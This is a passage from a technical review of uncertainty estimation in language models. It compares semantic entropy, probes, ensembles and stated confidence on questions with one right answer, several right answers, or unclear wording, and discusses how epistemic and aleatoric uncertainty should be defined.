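The results are hard to reconcile with a simple account of missing knowledge. Van Dijk suggests that a model without reliable knowledge spreads its attention widely because it has no particular token to attend to. But in the experiments, extremely concentrated attention was more common in wrong answers than in right ones. This fits the paper's other proposal, that hallucinations occur when a model's attention concentrates on misleading tokens. However, if both diffuse and concentrated attention can indicate an error, the theory is compatible with a result in either direction, so the direction found here does not test it.

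Using only attention to the question, before any answer was generated, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.77 on trivia. The paper takes this as a sign that some of the uncertainty is aleatoric and comes from unclear prompts. The uncertainty could equally come from clear questions about obscure subjects, which would make it epistemic. The classifier also selected different attention heads for different datasets and models, and no head was selected for all three models. A classifier trained on one task may therefore fail on another, but the study did not test this.

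### Where in the network the signal appears

Attention divergence was most informative in the middle layers, and semantic entropy was easiest to predict from the middle to late layers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) compares stages of the computation instead of layers. Attention heads and other components produce updates that add up to the hidden state, the hidden state determines the token probabilities, and the probabilities determine how often each meaning occurs in the sampled answers. Each stage can lose information from the one before, so an earlier stage should contain at least as much information about errors as a later one.

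To measure the difference, they trained classifiers to predict whether answers were correct. They started with features of the meanings of 20 sampled answers and added features from each earlier stage in turn. The table gives each classifier's AUROC on two sets of factual questions.

| Features included | Qwen2.5 7B, trivia | Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 |
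| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| + hidden states | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 |
| + component updates | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 |

The hidden states added fairly little overall, and the component updates added almost nothing. In a closer look at Qwen, the hidden states helped most with confident errors. These figures do not measure how well hidden states work without sampled answers, but they suggest that internal signals are useful mainly because they avoid the extra computation of sampling, and that they also help somewhat with confident errors.

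This benefit is available only to people who can read the model's internal state, such as the company that owns it, and not to customers who receive only text.

### Whether the signal is epistemic

The comparisons above show that internal scores predict errors, but not that they measure missing knowledge in particular. Liang and colleagues found that 146 of the 159 papers they surveyed tested uncertainty scores against correctness, while only three tested whether scores identify unclear or unanswerable questions. Of 41 methods that read hidden states, 34 estimate a property of the model's outputs, such as correctness or semantic entropy. Liang and colleagues count feature gaps among the other seven, which seems questionable because the method's weights are fitted to correctness labels.

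The claim that feature gaps measure epistemic uncertainty depends on the derivation, because the tests used questions that mostly have one right answer. On such questions the aleatoric part is close to zero, so any good predictor of errors would look epistemic. (The next section covers how probes do when several answers are right.) The honesty feature raises another problem. If a model understands the document but gives a false answer to please the user, its prediction is far from the true distribution, so the KL divergence counts this as epistemic uncertainty even though the model does not lack the knowledge.

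A better test would change what the model knows while keeping the question the same. Kossen's group came closest to this by giving Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which was around 0.9 for most questions without the passages, also fell when they were added, even though the probe had never seen such passages in training. This is good evidence that the probe responds to available knowledge, although a comparison with irrelevant passages of the same length would help rule out an effect of the longer prompt.

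A similar check is possible for feature gaps. Adding the correct answer to the document approximates the ideal model, so the distance between the hidden states with and without the answer could be used to estimate the true gap. If the score rose and fell with that distance, even among correct answers alone, that would be direct evidence that the score measures more than the chance of an error.

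## Testing the metrics where several answers are right

Most of the tests so far used questions with one right answer, where varying answers are a sign that something is wrong. The question about type 2 diabetes is different, because a model that knows the subject well might recommend metformin on one run and a sulfonylurea on the next. Tomov and colleagues, who supplied that example, proved that common uncertainty scores must track missing knowledge when one answer is right, but that this guarantee fails when several answers are right. They then built a set of questions to measure how much this matters.

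Epistemic uncertainty here means the KL divergence between the true distribution p* and the model's distribution p. When only one answer is right, this equals −ln of the probability the model gives that answer.

### Why entropy works when one answer is right

If a model's answers are spread out, no single answer can have a very high probability, and that includes the right one. Let α be the highest probability that any answer can have when the entropy is at least δ. Then

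if H(p) ≥ δ, epistemic uncertainty ≥ −ln α

The ten answers about the opening year of the Sydney Harbour Bridge had an entropy of 1.03 nats. With three possible years and that entropy, no year can have a probability above 0.51. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore at least 0.67, whichever year is right.

The guarantee for low entropy is weaker because of confident errors. Let γ be the lowest probability that the top answer can have when the entropy is at most δ. If the top answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 1 − γ, so the model pays a penalty of at least −ln(1 − γ). A model whose average penalty L is small cannot make many such errors. Among the questions with entropy of at most δ, the share with epistemic uncertainty of at most −ln γ is therefore at least

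1 − L / [−ln(1 − γ) × share of all questions with H(p) ≤ δ]

Suppose δ is 0.325, so that the top answer has a probability of at least 0.9 and each confident error carries a penalty of at least 2.30. If 80% of questions fall below this entropy and the average penalty is 0.3, then at least 84% of those low-entropy questions have epistemic uncertainty of 0.105 or less. With an average penalty of 1, the guaranteed share drops to 46%. The guarantee is useful only for a fairly accurate model, and it does not show which low-entropy answers are wrong.

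Similar reasoning applies to ensembles. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, so high mutual information implies high entropy and therefore high epistemic uncertainty. Low mutual information suggests low epistemic uncertainty only if the individual models are usually accurate.

### What changes when several answers are right

When several answers are right, the true distribution can be spread out too, as in the earlier example of a (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) split between suitable diabetes drugs, so high entropy no longer guarantees high epistemic uncertainty.

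Tomov and colleagues prove more generally that, for any model distribution p over K answers, the epistemic uncertainty could be zero or at least ln K, depending on the true distribution. It is zero if the true distribution is p itself. It is at least ln K if the true distribution puts all its probability on the least likely answer under p, which has a probability of at most 1/K. For p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the two values are 0 and 1.61. Any score computed from p alone, including semantic entropy, is the same in both cases and so can't distinguish them.

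This proof alone does not show that ambiguity is the problem, because even when only one answer is right, no function of the model's probabilities can tell a confident error from a confident right answer. Ambiguity also makes high entropy an unreliable warning of error.

According to an appendix to the paper, the difficulty comes from not knowing how ambiguous a question is. If we knew that two answers were equally right, we could calculate the epistemic uncertainty exactly. A prediction of (0.5, 0.5) would have none, while (0.9, 0.1) would have 0.51. For such a question, low entropy indicates high epistemic uncertainty, so an entropy threshold that works for trivia would flag the better predictions.

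Ensembles have the same weakness. Suppose three models are each certain of a different drug. Their average prediction is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), with an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Each model has an entropy of zero, so the mutual information is also ln 3, the highest possible value for three answers. But if the three drugs are equally suitable, the average prediction matches the true distribution and its epistemic uncertainty is zero. If all three models instead predict (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the mutual information is zero but the epistemic uncertainty is 0.93 nats.

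The first example depends on treating the models' average as the system's prediction. Each model alone is far from the true distribution, because it gives no probability to two suitable drugs. If someone uses only one model and checks it against the others, the disagreement does show that this model leaves out suitable drugs, although the one it recommends is fine.

### Questions with estimated answer distributions

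To test the scores, Tomov and colleagues needed the true distribution of answers to each question, which they estimated from how often English Wikipedia states each right answer.

The questions came from two existing datasets, and GPT-4.1 mini rewrote them to ask for a single answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" A search of 65 million passages then found those containing both a keyword from the question and one of the right answers. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, checked whether each passage stated the fact. For example, a passage that calls Steve Jobs the CEO of Apple should not count as evidence that he founded it. For the fire triangle, the search found heat 31 times, fuel 32 and oxygen 25, which gives a distribution of (0.35, 0.36, 0.29).

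The resulting datasets are MAQA*, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA*, with 2,553. AmbigQA* comes from AmbigQA, the Google queries used to test clarification ensembling, so some of its questions have several answers because they are unclear. MAQA* is the cleaner test of output variability. Its answers are also more evenly spread, with an average entropy of 1.11 nats compared with 0.64 for AmbigQA*.

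The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, each as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as a version further trained to follow instructions. They sampled 30 answers per question to estimate each model's distribution. They evaluated each score by its concordance, the chance that it correctly ranks two questions by epistemic uncertainty. Like AUROC, concordance is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering.

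The table shows the results for the base version of Gemma, with trivia questions as the comparison. The mutual information comes from an ensemble of all three base models.

| Score | Trivia, one right answer | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| SAR, which gives relevant words more weight | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
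| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Small neural network on hidden states | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Semantic entropy, the best metric on trivia, was little better than guessing on MAQA*, and the ensemble was no better than guessing. Iterative prompting checks whether a model changes its answer after a wrong answer is added to the prompt. It was designed for questions with several right answers, but its concordance on MAQA* was between 0.53 and 0.60 for the six models.

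The concordance on AmbigQA* is low but not random. The researchers also tested only whether semantic entropy could separate questions with epistemic uncertainty above a threshold from those below it. For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.78 on AmbigQA*, depending on the threshold, and 0.54 to 0.58 on MAQA*. They attribute the higher values to the many AmbigQA* questions where one answer has nearly all the counts. The test also makes it less likely that scores failed on MAQA* only because its questions were too similar in epistemic uncertainty to rank.

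The metrics performed worse as the true entropy increased. On the most ambiguous questions, many of them correlated negatively with epistemic uncertainty, as expected if low entropy in the model's answers indicates high epistemic uncertainty there.

### Probes, model size and instruction training

The proofs do not cover probes, because a hidden state can contain information that the answer distribution lacks. Tomov and colleagues trained probes to predict epistemic uncertainty from the hidden state at the end of the question. They conclude from the results that hidden states add nothing to what the answer distribution shows.

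That conclusion seems too strong. The linear probe was the weakest score on trivia for Gemma, but on MAQA* it beat semantic entropy for all six models, with a concordance of up to 0.65. It was also trained on only about 312 MAQA* questions at a time, which is very few for a hidden state with thousands of numbers, so more training questions might improve it. For now, these results give reason to doubt that probes trained and tested on trivia measure missing knowledge in general.

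The problem was worse in larger models. In the Gemma 3 family, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.93 for the 27-billion-parameter model on trivia, but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. The researchers' explanation is that a small model often knows none of the right answers, so its answers vary because it is guessing, while a larger model knows more of them, so the remaining variation has less to do with ignorance. If this pattern holds for newer models, semantic entropy will become less useful on questions with several right answers as models improve.

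Models trained to follow instructions gave the same answer almost every time to most questions, including those with several right answers. As a result, the concordance of semantic entropy on trivia fell from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen, though it rose slightly for Llama. On MAQA*, the measured epistemic uncertainty also increased, because a model that always gives one answer is far from a distribution spread over three answers.

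### Whether a good model must match the frequencies

The method penalizes a model for always giving the same right answer, and it is not clear that it should. One question asks for the name of a princess in *Frozen*, and the estimated distribution is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but its epistemic uncertainty is about 0.89 because the method assigns a probability of 0.01 to any right answer the model does not produce. Another model might answer Elsa half the time, Anna a quarter of the time, and Moana, who is from a different film, the rest of the time. Its epistemic uncertainty would be only 0.29, although a quarter of its answers would be wrong.

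By this measure, a model can lack knowledge without making errors. This makes sense when the relative likelihood of the answers matters, as when a doctor asks which disease a patient has. A model that mentions only the most common disease leaves out relevant information. But when Elsa and Anna are both right answers, neither is more correct than the other. Wikipedia may also mention one drug more often than another because the drug is older or more controversial, not because it suits more patients.

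Tomov and colleagues argue that the distribution in the training text is the right target because an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce it. They cite earlier findings that models' output probabilities correlate with how often facts occur in text. They also found that the models they tested came closer to the estimated distribution when the answers appeared more often in Wikipedia, though this could be partly because higher counts give better estimates. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as the training data grows.

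Their robustness checks address the accuracy of the estimates:

- They repeated the counting on two other large text collections, RedPajama and the Pile. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the resulting distributions was between 0.05 and 0.10, where the maximum is 0.69. The concordance of semantic entropy for Gemma stayed between 0.53 and 0.55 on MAQA* and between 0.60 and 0.66 on AmbigQA*.
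- They treated the counts as uncertain, replacing each estimated distribution with a range of plausible ones. This lowered the concordance further, to 0.50 and 0.56 under the weakest assumption about the counts.

These checks make it unlikely that counting errors explain the results, but they do not address the objection, because they all rely on the assumption that frequency in text is the right target.

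Dai and colleagues avoid both problems with their simulated worlds. One of their memos describes a healthcare company during a recession, and the company's exact chance of defaulting within a year is 0.123. A model asked for that probability should answer 0.123. However, they scored the probabilities that models report and did not test semantic entropy or ensembles, so we don't yet know how those two methods would do with exact targets.

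Another approach is to mark answers right or wrong again, but accept any of the right ones (the next section covers such tests in more detail). Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested six uncertainty scores this way on five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The error rate closely followed semantic entropy on clear questions, but was similar at low and high entropy on ambiguous ones. The main finding of Tomov's group therefore does not depend entirely on corpus frequencies.

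Staliūnaitė and colleagues improved error prediction by training separate predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions. For some scores, information about ambiguity raised the PRR by more than 0.10. They used a language model to label questions, and its labels suggest that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, although researchers, including Tomov's group, usually treat the dataset as having one right answer per question.

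Staliūnaitė and colleagues report, however, that Yang, Yoo and Lee (2025), who created the original MAQA dataset, found that entropy and consistency between answers remained good indicators when several answers were right. The two results are compatible because Yang's group asked models to list all the right answers at once. A model that knows all of them should give much the same list every time, so having several right answers need not add variation.

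### What mutual information measures

Tomov's results depend on defining epistemic uncertainty as distance from the truth. Someone who defines it as mutual information could reply that the ensemble measured it correctly and the test used the wrong target. But researchers had criticized mutual information on other grounds well before Tomov's results.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. For example, suppose one coin has a completely unknown bias, so every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and a second coin is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. We know more about the second coin, since a single toss will reveal which kind it is. But the mutual information is 0.69 nats for the second coin and only 0.19 for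 the first (1.00 and 0.28 in bits, the unit the paper uses).

The calculation is correct, as Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge. For each coin, the total uncertainty about the next toss is 0.69 nats. Learning the exact bias of the first coin would still leave 0.50 nats on average, while learning which kind the second coin is would leave none. Mutual information therefore measures how much of the uncertainty about the next outcome would disappear if we knew which hypothesis was true, which is useful to know but is not highest when we know least.

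They also object to adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum at the start of learning. If the two kinds sum to the total on the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even for a fair coin. In practice, the estimate of the aleatoric part depends on what the model has learned. When they trained image classifiers on increasing amounts of data, the estimate often started high and fell, even though the noise in the images had not changed. They did not test language models, but the formulas are the same.

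Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think the trouble is that researchers use two words for too many quantities, all of which can differ. "Aleatoric" can refer to randomness in the training data, randomness in the test data, the average entropy of the models in an ensemble, or the entropy that would remain after training on unlimited data. "Epistemic" can refer to uncertainty about a model's parameters, mutual information, or how much training on unlimited data would reduce entropy.

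Mutual information is only an estimate of that fall in entropy, and it can be a poor one. For the coin of unknown bias, the estimate is 0.19 nats, but seeing many tosses will reduce the entropy of the next one by nothing if the coin is fair and by 0.69 nats if it is two-headed.

Bickford Smith's group propose starting from a decision instead. A person chooses an action and a loss function, which measures how bad each action would be for each outcome. The uncertainty is the loss the person expects from the best available action, given their current beliefs. If the task is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, the uncertainty equals the variance. If the task is to state probabilities and the loss is −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, it equals the entropy. The reducible part of the uncertainty is how much some specified new data should lower it.

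For the diabetes question, this approach gives different results for different users. If the model is certain that all three drugs are suitable, a patient who needs only one loses nothing, however evenly the model divides its recommendations. Someone estimating how often doctors prescribe each drug needs the whole distribution. The approach avoids arguments over the two words, but it requires a loss function, and how people will use a general chatbot's answer is seldom known. The result also depends on the model's own beliefs, so a confident error would still have low uncertainty.

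### Whether epistemic uncertainty must be reducible

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data can remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition can contradict using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty.

The proof uses a hidden bit, a value that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose box A shows heads or tails at random each time someone opens it, and box B contains one card, red or blue, which never changes. All the training data comes from box A, but the question is about the colour of the card in box B.

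The uncertainty about the card is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. All of it is mutual information between the hidden bit and the answer, so it is entirely epistemic by the usual measure. But it is not epistemic by the textbook definition, because a million more records from box A would not reduce it. Those records contain no information about box B. It cannot be aleatoric either, because someone who knew the hidden bit would have no uncertainty, and looking inside box B would reveal that bit.

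Young therefore proposes three categories:

| Kind of uncertainty | What removes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, even if the hidden facts are known | The next result from box A |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | The bias of a coin, given more tosses |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | The card in box B |

For a language model, an unpublished sales figure would be in the last category. One internal document would supply the figure, whereas more web text would not help. The distinction matters because a single epistemic score does not show whether to collect more of the same data or a different kind.

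Training data is rarely cut off from a question as completely as box A is from box B. Young shows that if even a small share of the data comes from box B, more data eventually removes the uncertainty. But if only one record in a thousand is from box B, it takes about a thousand records to reduce the uncertainty much.

This kind of uncertainty is also hard to recognize from the outside. Young points out that if more data brings no improvement, the model may just be learning slowly. Dai and colleagues found that extra labelled examples improved one model's probability estimates for simulated peer review and credit risk, but hardly changed them for detecting hidden messages. The hidden-message examples did contain the relevant pattern, so the remaining uncertainty was reducible in principle.

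The hidden bit also causes problems for ensembles. Young trained eight small networks on a noisy version of the problem, with the hidden bit redrawn many times during training. The true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats, but the disagreement between the networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because all of them learned to make the best prediction, which was even odds. An ensemble score would therefore have shown almost no epistemic uncertainty.

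### The defence of the two-way split

The contradiction disappears if "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same, because one look at the card would then count. Young accepts this, but argues that reducibility then depends on which data one is allowed to collect, which is the point of the three categories. Young also argues that researchers act on the stricter definition even if few would defend it. For example, some test an epistemic score by checking that it falls as the training set grows, and some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source. The proof is therefore a stronger objection to these practices than to the distinction.

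Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction more directly. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) reports their position that the distinction's alleged failures are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". On this view, the two coins are a reason to replace mutual information with a better measure, but the idea it was supposed to capture is still sound.

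This defence is easiest to maintain if the definition is based on knowledge instead of reducibility. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, describes aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true distribution. Such a person would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if several outcomes were likely, as with suitable diabetes drugs. The definition also handles the card case, because someone who did not know the card's colour would lack knowledge, whatever data was available.

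Even with this defence, the split still depends on how the problem is described. It also depends on the model, because a richer model that tracks more variables may explain what another model treats as noise, according to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026). *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) says that whether uncertainty can be reduced also depends on what one counts as knowledge.

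Critics see this as a reason to give up the two categories. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post by Kirchhof's group, reviews popular definitions that contradict each other and suggests thinking of a spectrum of uncertainties instead. The defenders' position seems reasonable as long as researchers state what information the question includes, which model they use and which data they could still collect. Otherwise, two studies can use the same word for different things.

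Alamri and colleagues offer a way to proceed without settling the dispute. They derive the measures from a single quantity, the average surprise if answers came from the models and one judged them by the true distribution. For an ensemble with an average prediction p̄, it splits into three parts:

average surprise = KL(p̄ ‖ p*) + mutual information + average entropy of the models

The first term, called grounding, measures how far the average prediction is from reality. (It uses the two distributions in the opposite order from the KL divergence in Tomov's definition.) For the three models that are each certain of a different suitable drug, grounding and average entropy are zero and mutual information is ln 3. If the three models were all nearly certain of the same unsuitable drug, mutual information and average entropy would be close to zero and grounding would be very large.

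Only the last two terms can be calculated from the models' predictions. Calculating grounding requires information about the true distribution, and Tomov's proof implies that no further processing of the answer distribution can supply it. Tomov and colleagues therefore suggest changing how models are trained, for example by using pairs of answers to the same question, which a later section covers.

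## One question in three versions

Tomov's group compared scores on trivia with scores on a separate set of questions with several right answers. The two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, which could have affected the results. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using three versions of each question. One version has a single right answer, another accepts any of several answers, and the third leaves out a detail needed to answer it.

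### How the researchers wrote the questions

| Version | Question | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | Which Indo-Aryan language of the Jammu region did India add to its list of recognized languages in 2003? | Dogri |
| Several right answers | What is one of India's officially recognized languages? | Any language on the list, such as Hindi, Tamil or Dogri |
| Unclear | Which Indo-Aryan language of that region does India officially recognize? | "Which region do you mean?" |

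The one-answer and unclear versions adapt an example from the researchers' instructions to GPT-5, which drafted the questions. The middle version is an illustration written for this report.

Goloburda's group started with 592 questions from *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), a dataset of questions that ask for a full list of answers. These average 4.5 right answers each. To make a one-answer version, the researchers picked one answer at random, and GPT-5 rewrote the question with a clue that fitted only that answer. For the several-answers version, GPT-5 changed the request for a full list into a request for one item, so a question about the two main factions in the English Civil War now asked for just one of them. For the unclear version, GPT-5 removed an essential detail from the one-answer version.

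Graduate students then accepted, edited or rejected every question, and used Google to check the answers to the one-answer versions. The unclear versions needed the most work. The students edited 218 of them and rejected 26, compared with 48 edited and one rejected among the several-answers versions. With loose instructions, GPT-5 often removed so much context that only "Who said that?" remained. With stricter instructions, it left in too much. The researchers discarded every triplet that had a rejected question, which left 539.

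### Results across the three versions

The researchers tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models. Five scores use token probabilities, five use agreement between sampled answers, and five combine the two. To get the last score, stated confidence, the researchers gave the model its own answer again and prompted it for the probability that the answer was correct.

GPT-5 judged the answers. For unclear questions, it counted a request for clarification or a refusal as right and any definite answer as wrong, even one that guessed the missing detail correctly. Llama 3.1 8B asked for clarification or refused on 19 of the 539 unclear questions, Qwen2.5 14B on four, and the other three models on none. However, the prompt told the models to give only the answer, in one sentence, so they might ask for clarification more often in an ordinary conversation.

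The table gives the PRR of six of the scores, averaged over the five models. The "unclear" column mixes the unclear questions with the one-answer versions, and the last column mixes all three versions. The researchers dropped at most 75% of the answers when calculating PRR.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | Unclear | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
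| Number of different meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| CoCoA with token entropy | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density measures how much probability the model assigns to answers close in meaning to its main answer. CoCoA multiplies a token-based uncertainty score by how much the main answer differs from the sampled ones.

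The averages for all 16 scores fell in each of the three harder settings. The average for stated confidence, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, fell furthest when several answers were right, from 0.611 to 0.262. No score led in more than one column. Semantic entropy was the best of the 16 when several answers were right, but it never beat the probability of the whole answer, which needs no extra samples, by more than 0.012.

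Rankings from ordinary benchmarks do not carry over to these questions. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 uncertainty scores on trivia, mathematics and programming. Two scores based on agreement between samples did best overall. One of them, Deg, measures how much the sampled answers differ on average. In Goloburda's tests, Deg ranked 13th of 16 even on questions with one right answer, so ambiguity cannot fully explain the difference in ranking.

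### Why the scores fail in opposite directions

Having several right answers makes the uncertainty scores too high. Suppose a model knows N right answers and divides its probability evenly among them. Each answer then has a probability of 1/N, so the score based on the probability of the whole answer is

−ln(1/N) = ln N

This is 0.69 nats for the two factions in the English Civil War and 3.09 for the 22 languages on India's list. A wrong guess with a probability of 0.2 scores only 1.61, so it would look more reliable than a right answer from a model that knows all 22 languages. A real model would probably favour Hindi, which would lower its average score. Scores based on agreement have the same problem, because two samples from the even distribution would match only one time in N.

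The number of right answers varies between questions, so the uncertainty scores partly measure how many there are. The scores also rise for right answers in particular, which brings them closer to the scores of wrong answers. The ranking would be unaffected if all scores rose by the same amount.

Unclear questions can instead produce low uncertainty scores. A model that reads "that region" as Punjab might answer "Punjabi" every time with high probability. Its semantic entropy would be zero, although the user might have meant Jammu. Other models switch between readings, which raises their scores. Goloburda and colleagues found both patterns, so agreement between samples is not a reliable sign that a question is clear.

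### Differences between models

The averages hide large differences between models, as the PRRs for semantic entropy and stated confidence show.

| Model | Semantic entropy, one answer | Semantic entropy, several answers | Semantic entropy, unclear | Stated confidence, one answer | Stated confidence, several answers | Stated confidence, unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.530 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.333 |
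| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.392 | 0.572 | 0.400 | 0.528 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.478 | 0.764 | 0.076 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.389 | 0.855 | 0.295 | 0.305 |

On questions with several right answers, four of the 16 scores improved for Llama 3.1 8B and seven for Qwen, by at most 0.064. The researchers suggest that a small model may know only one of the right answers and repeat it, which keeps its uncertainty scores low, while a larger model knows more of them and spreads its probability across them. This fits the trend with model size that Tomov's group found. But Gemma is smaller than Qwen, and all 16 scores got worse for it, so size is not the only factor. On unclear questions, every score did worse for every model.

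Most of the average drop for several right answers comes from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, and some of it may not be due to the scores. Naming any official language of India should be easier than naming Dogri, and the three smaller models got more of the several-answers versions right. The two larger models got fewer right. Llama got 84.6%, compared with 88.5%, and GPT-4.1 got 91.8%, compared with 94.8%. GPT-5 may have marked some right answers as wrong because some lists of accepted answers are incomplete. A person who checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with at least 98% of them for each version, but used the same lists.

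GPT-4.1 also made very few errors (28 on the one-answer versions and 44 on the several-answers versions), so the 0.855 for its stated confidence is a rough estimate. When the researchers mixed in the unclear questions, these accounted for 539 of its 567 errors, so that setting mainly tests whether a score can distinguish unclear questions from clear ones. GPT-4.1's stated confidence did this badly. The paper describes stated confidence as particularly good at detecting ambiguity, and generally better in larger models, but its own figures for GPT-4.1 do not fit that description.

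A smaller test covered two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which do not provide token probabilities, so the researchers could use only stated confidence and four scores based on agreement. All five performed worse in every harder setting. For GPT-5.6, the PRR of Deg fell from 0.623 with one right answer to 0.180 with several, and the number of different meanings did slightly worse than random rejection, at −0.029. Stated confidence held up better, and with all three versions mixed it was the best of the five for both models, at 0.542 for GPT-5.4 and 0.422 for GPT-5.6.

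### A different action for each source

Goloburda and colleagues chose these three sources of uncertainty partly because each calls for a different action. A system cannot determine which action to take from a single threshold on an uncertainty score.

| Source | Useful action | Likely mistake with a single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Look it up or abstain | Accepting a confident error |
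| Several right answers | Give one of them | Withholding a right answer |
| Unclear question | Ask the user | Answering the wrong question with confidence |

Ou and colleagues list retrieval as one remedy for missing knowledge. The system searches for documents and adds them to the prompt. Searching for every question takes time and money, so a system could search only when a score is high. Suppose it searches whenever the probability of the model's answer is below 0.5, meaning a score above 0.69. If a model divides its probability evenly among three suitable diabetes drugs, its score is 1.10 and the system searches, although any of the three answers would be fine. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95, the score is 0.05 and the system doesn't search, although a search would help most in this case.

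An unclear question can also get a score of 0.05. Lowering the threshold would trigger a search, but the search would probably use the model's guess about what the user meant. The system should therefore check whether the question is clear before deciding whether to search. Search results can also add uncertainty, because documents may contradict the model or each other.

A threshold is safer where each task has one correct result, as in the programming system by Wei and colleagues that switched to a larger model when the smaller ones struggled. A search could replace the larger model, but it would need its own test because it can fail in ways that a larger model does not.

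For questions with several right answers, asking for the full list may help. Yang and colleagues did this with the original MAQA questions and measured the entropy of the first token of each answer. On factual questions, the AUROC for Mistral 7B was 0.687, compared with 0.690 on questions with one right answer. For Qwen1.5 7B, it was 0.644, compared with 0.718. The two sets contained different questions, so this comparison is less controlled than the one using triplets.

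### Using ambiguity to predict errors

A system can also keep its uncertainty score and interpret it differently when a question seems ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues did this with the separate error predictors for ambiguous and clear questions described earlier. Another small model estimates the probability a that the question is ambiguous, and the method combines the two predictions:

combined prediction = (1 − a) × clear-question prediction + a × ambiguous-question prediction

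A second version of the method uses one error predictor and adjusts its output in proportion to the ambiguity estimate, a. One example question was how many levels *Pac-Man* has. The accepted answers are 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops increasing. The predicted chance of an error was 73.8% from semantic entropy alone and 0.0% with the ambiguity estimate included. For the number of lines in a sonnet, which has one right answer, the method predicted a 1.2% chance of an error.

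The estimates of *a* were 0.53 for *Pac-Man* and 0.44 for the sonnet, so the method barely distinguished the ambiguous question from the clear one. A predicted error of zero is also hard to justify, because the study's models made more errors on ambiguous questions than clear ones in both AmbigQA and TriviaQA.

The next table gives the PRR for Qwen3 14B with the two combined predictors. In the last column, the dataset's label, 0 or 1, replaces the estimate of a.

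| Uncertainty score and dataset | Without ambiguity | With estimated ambiguity | With ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| Iterative prompting, TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| All scores together, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| All scores together, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

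The estimates raised the PRR of semantic entropy by about 0.1 on both datasets, and the second version of the method did about as well (0.508 and 0.761). The estimates often helped more than the labels they were trained to predict, which is odd because they are not very accurate. For this model, their AUROC for recognizing ambiguous questions was about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA.

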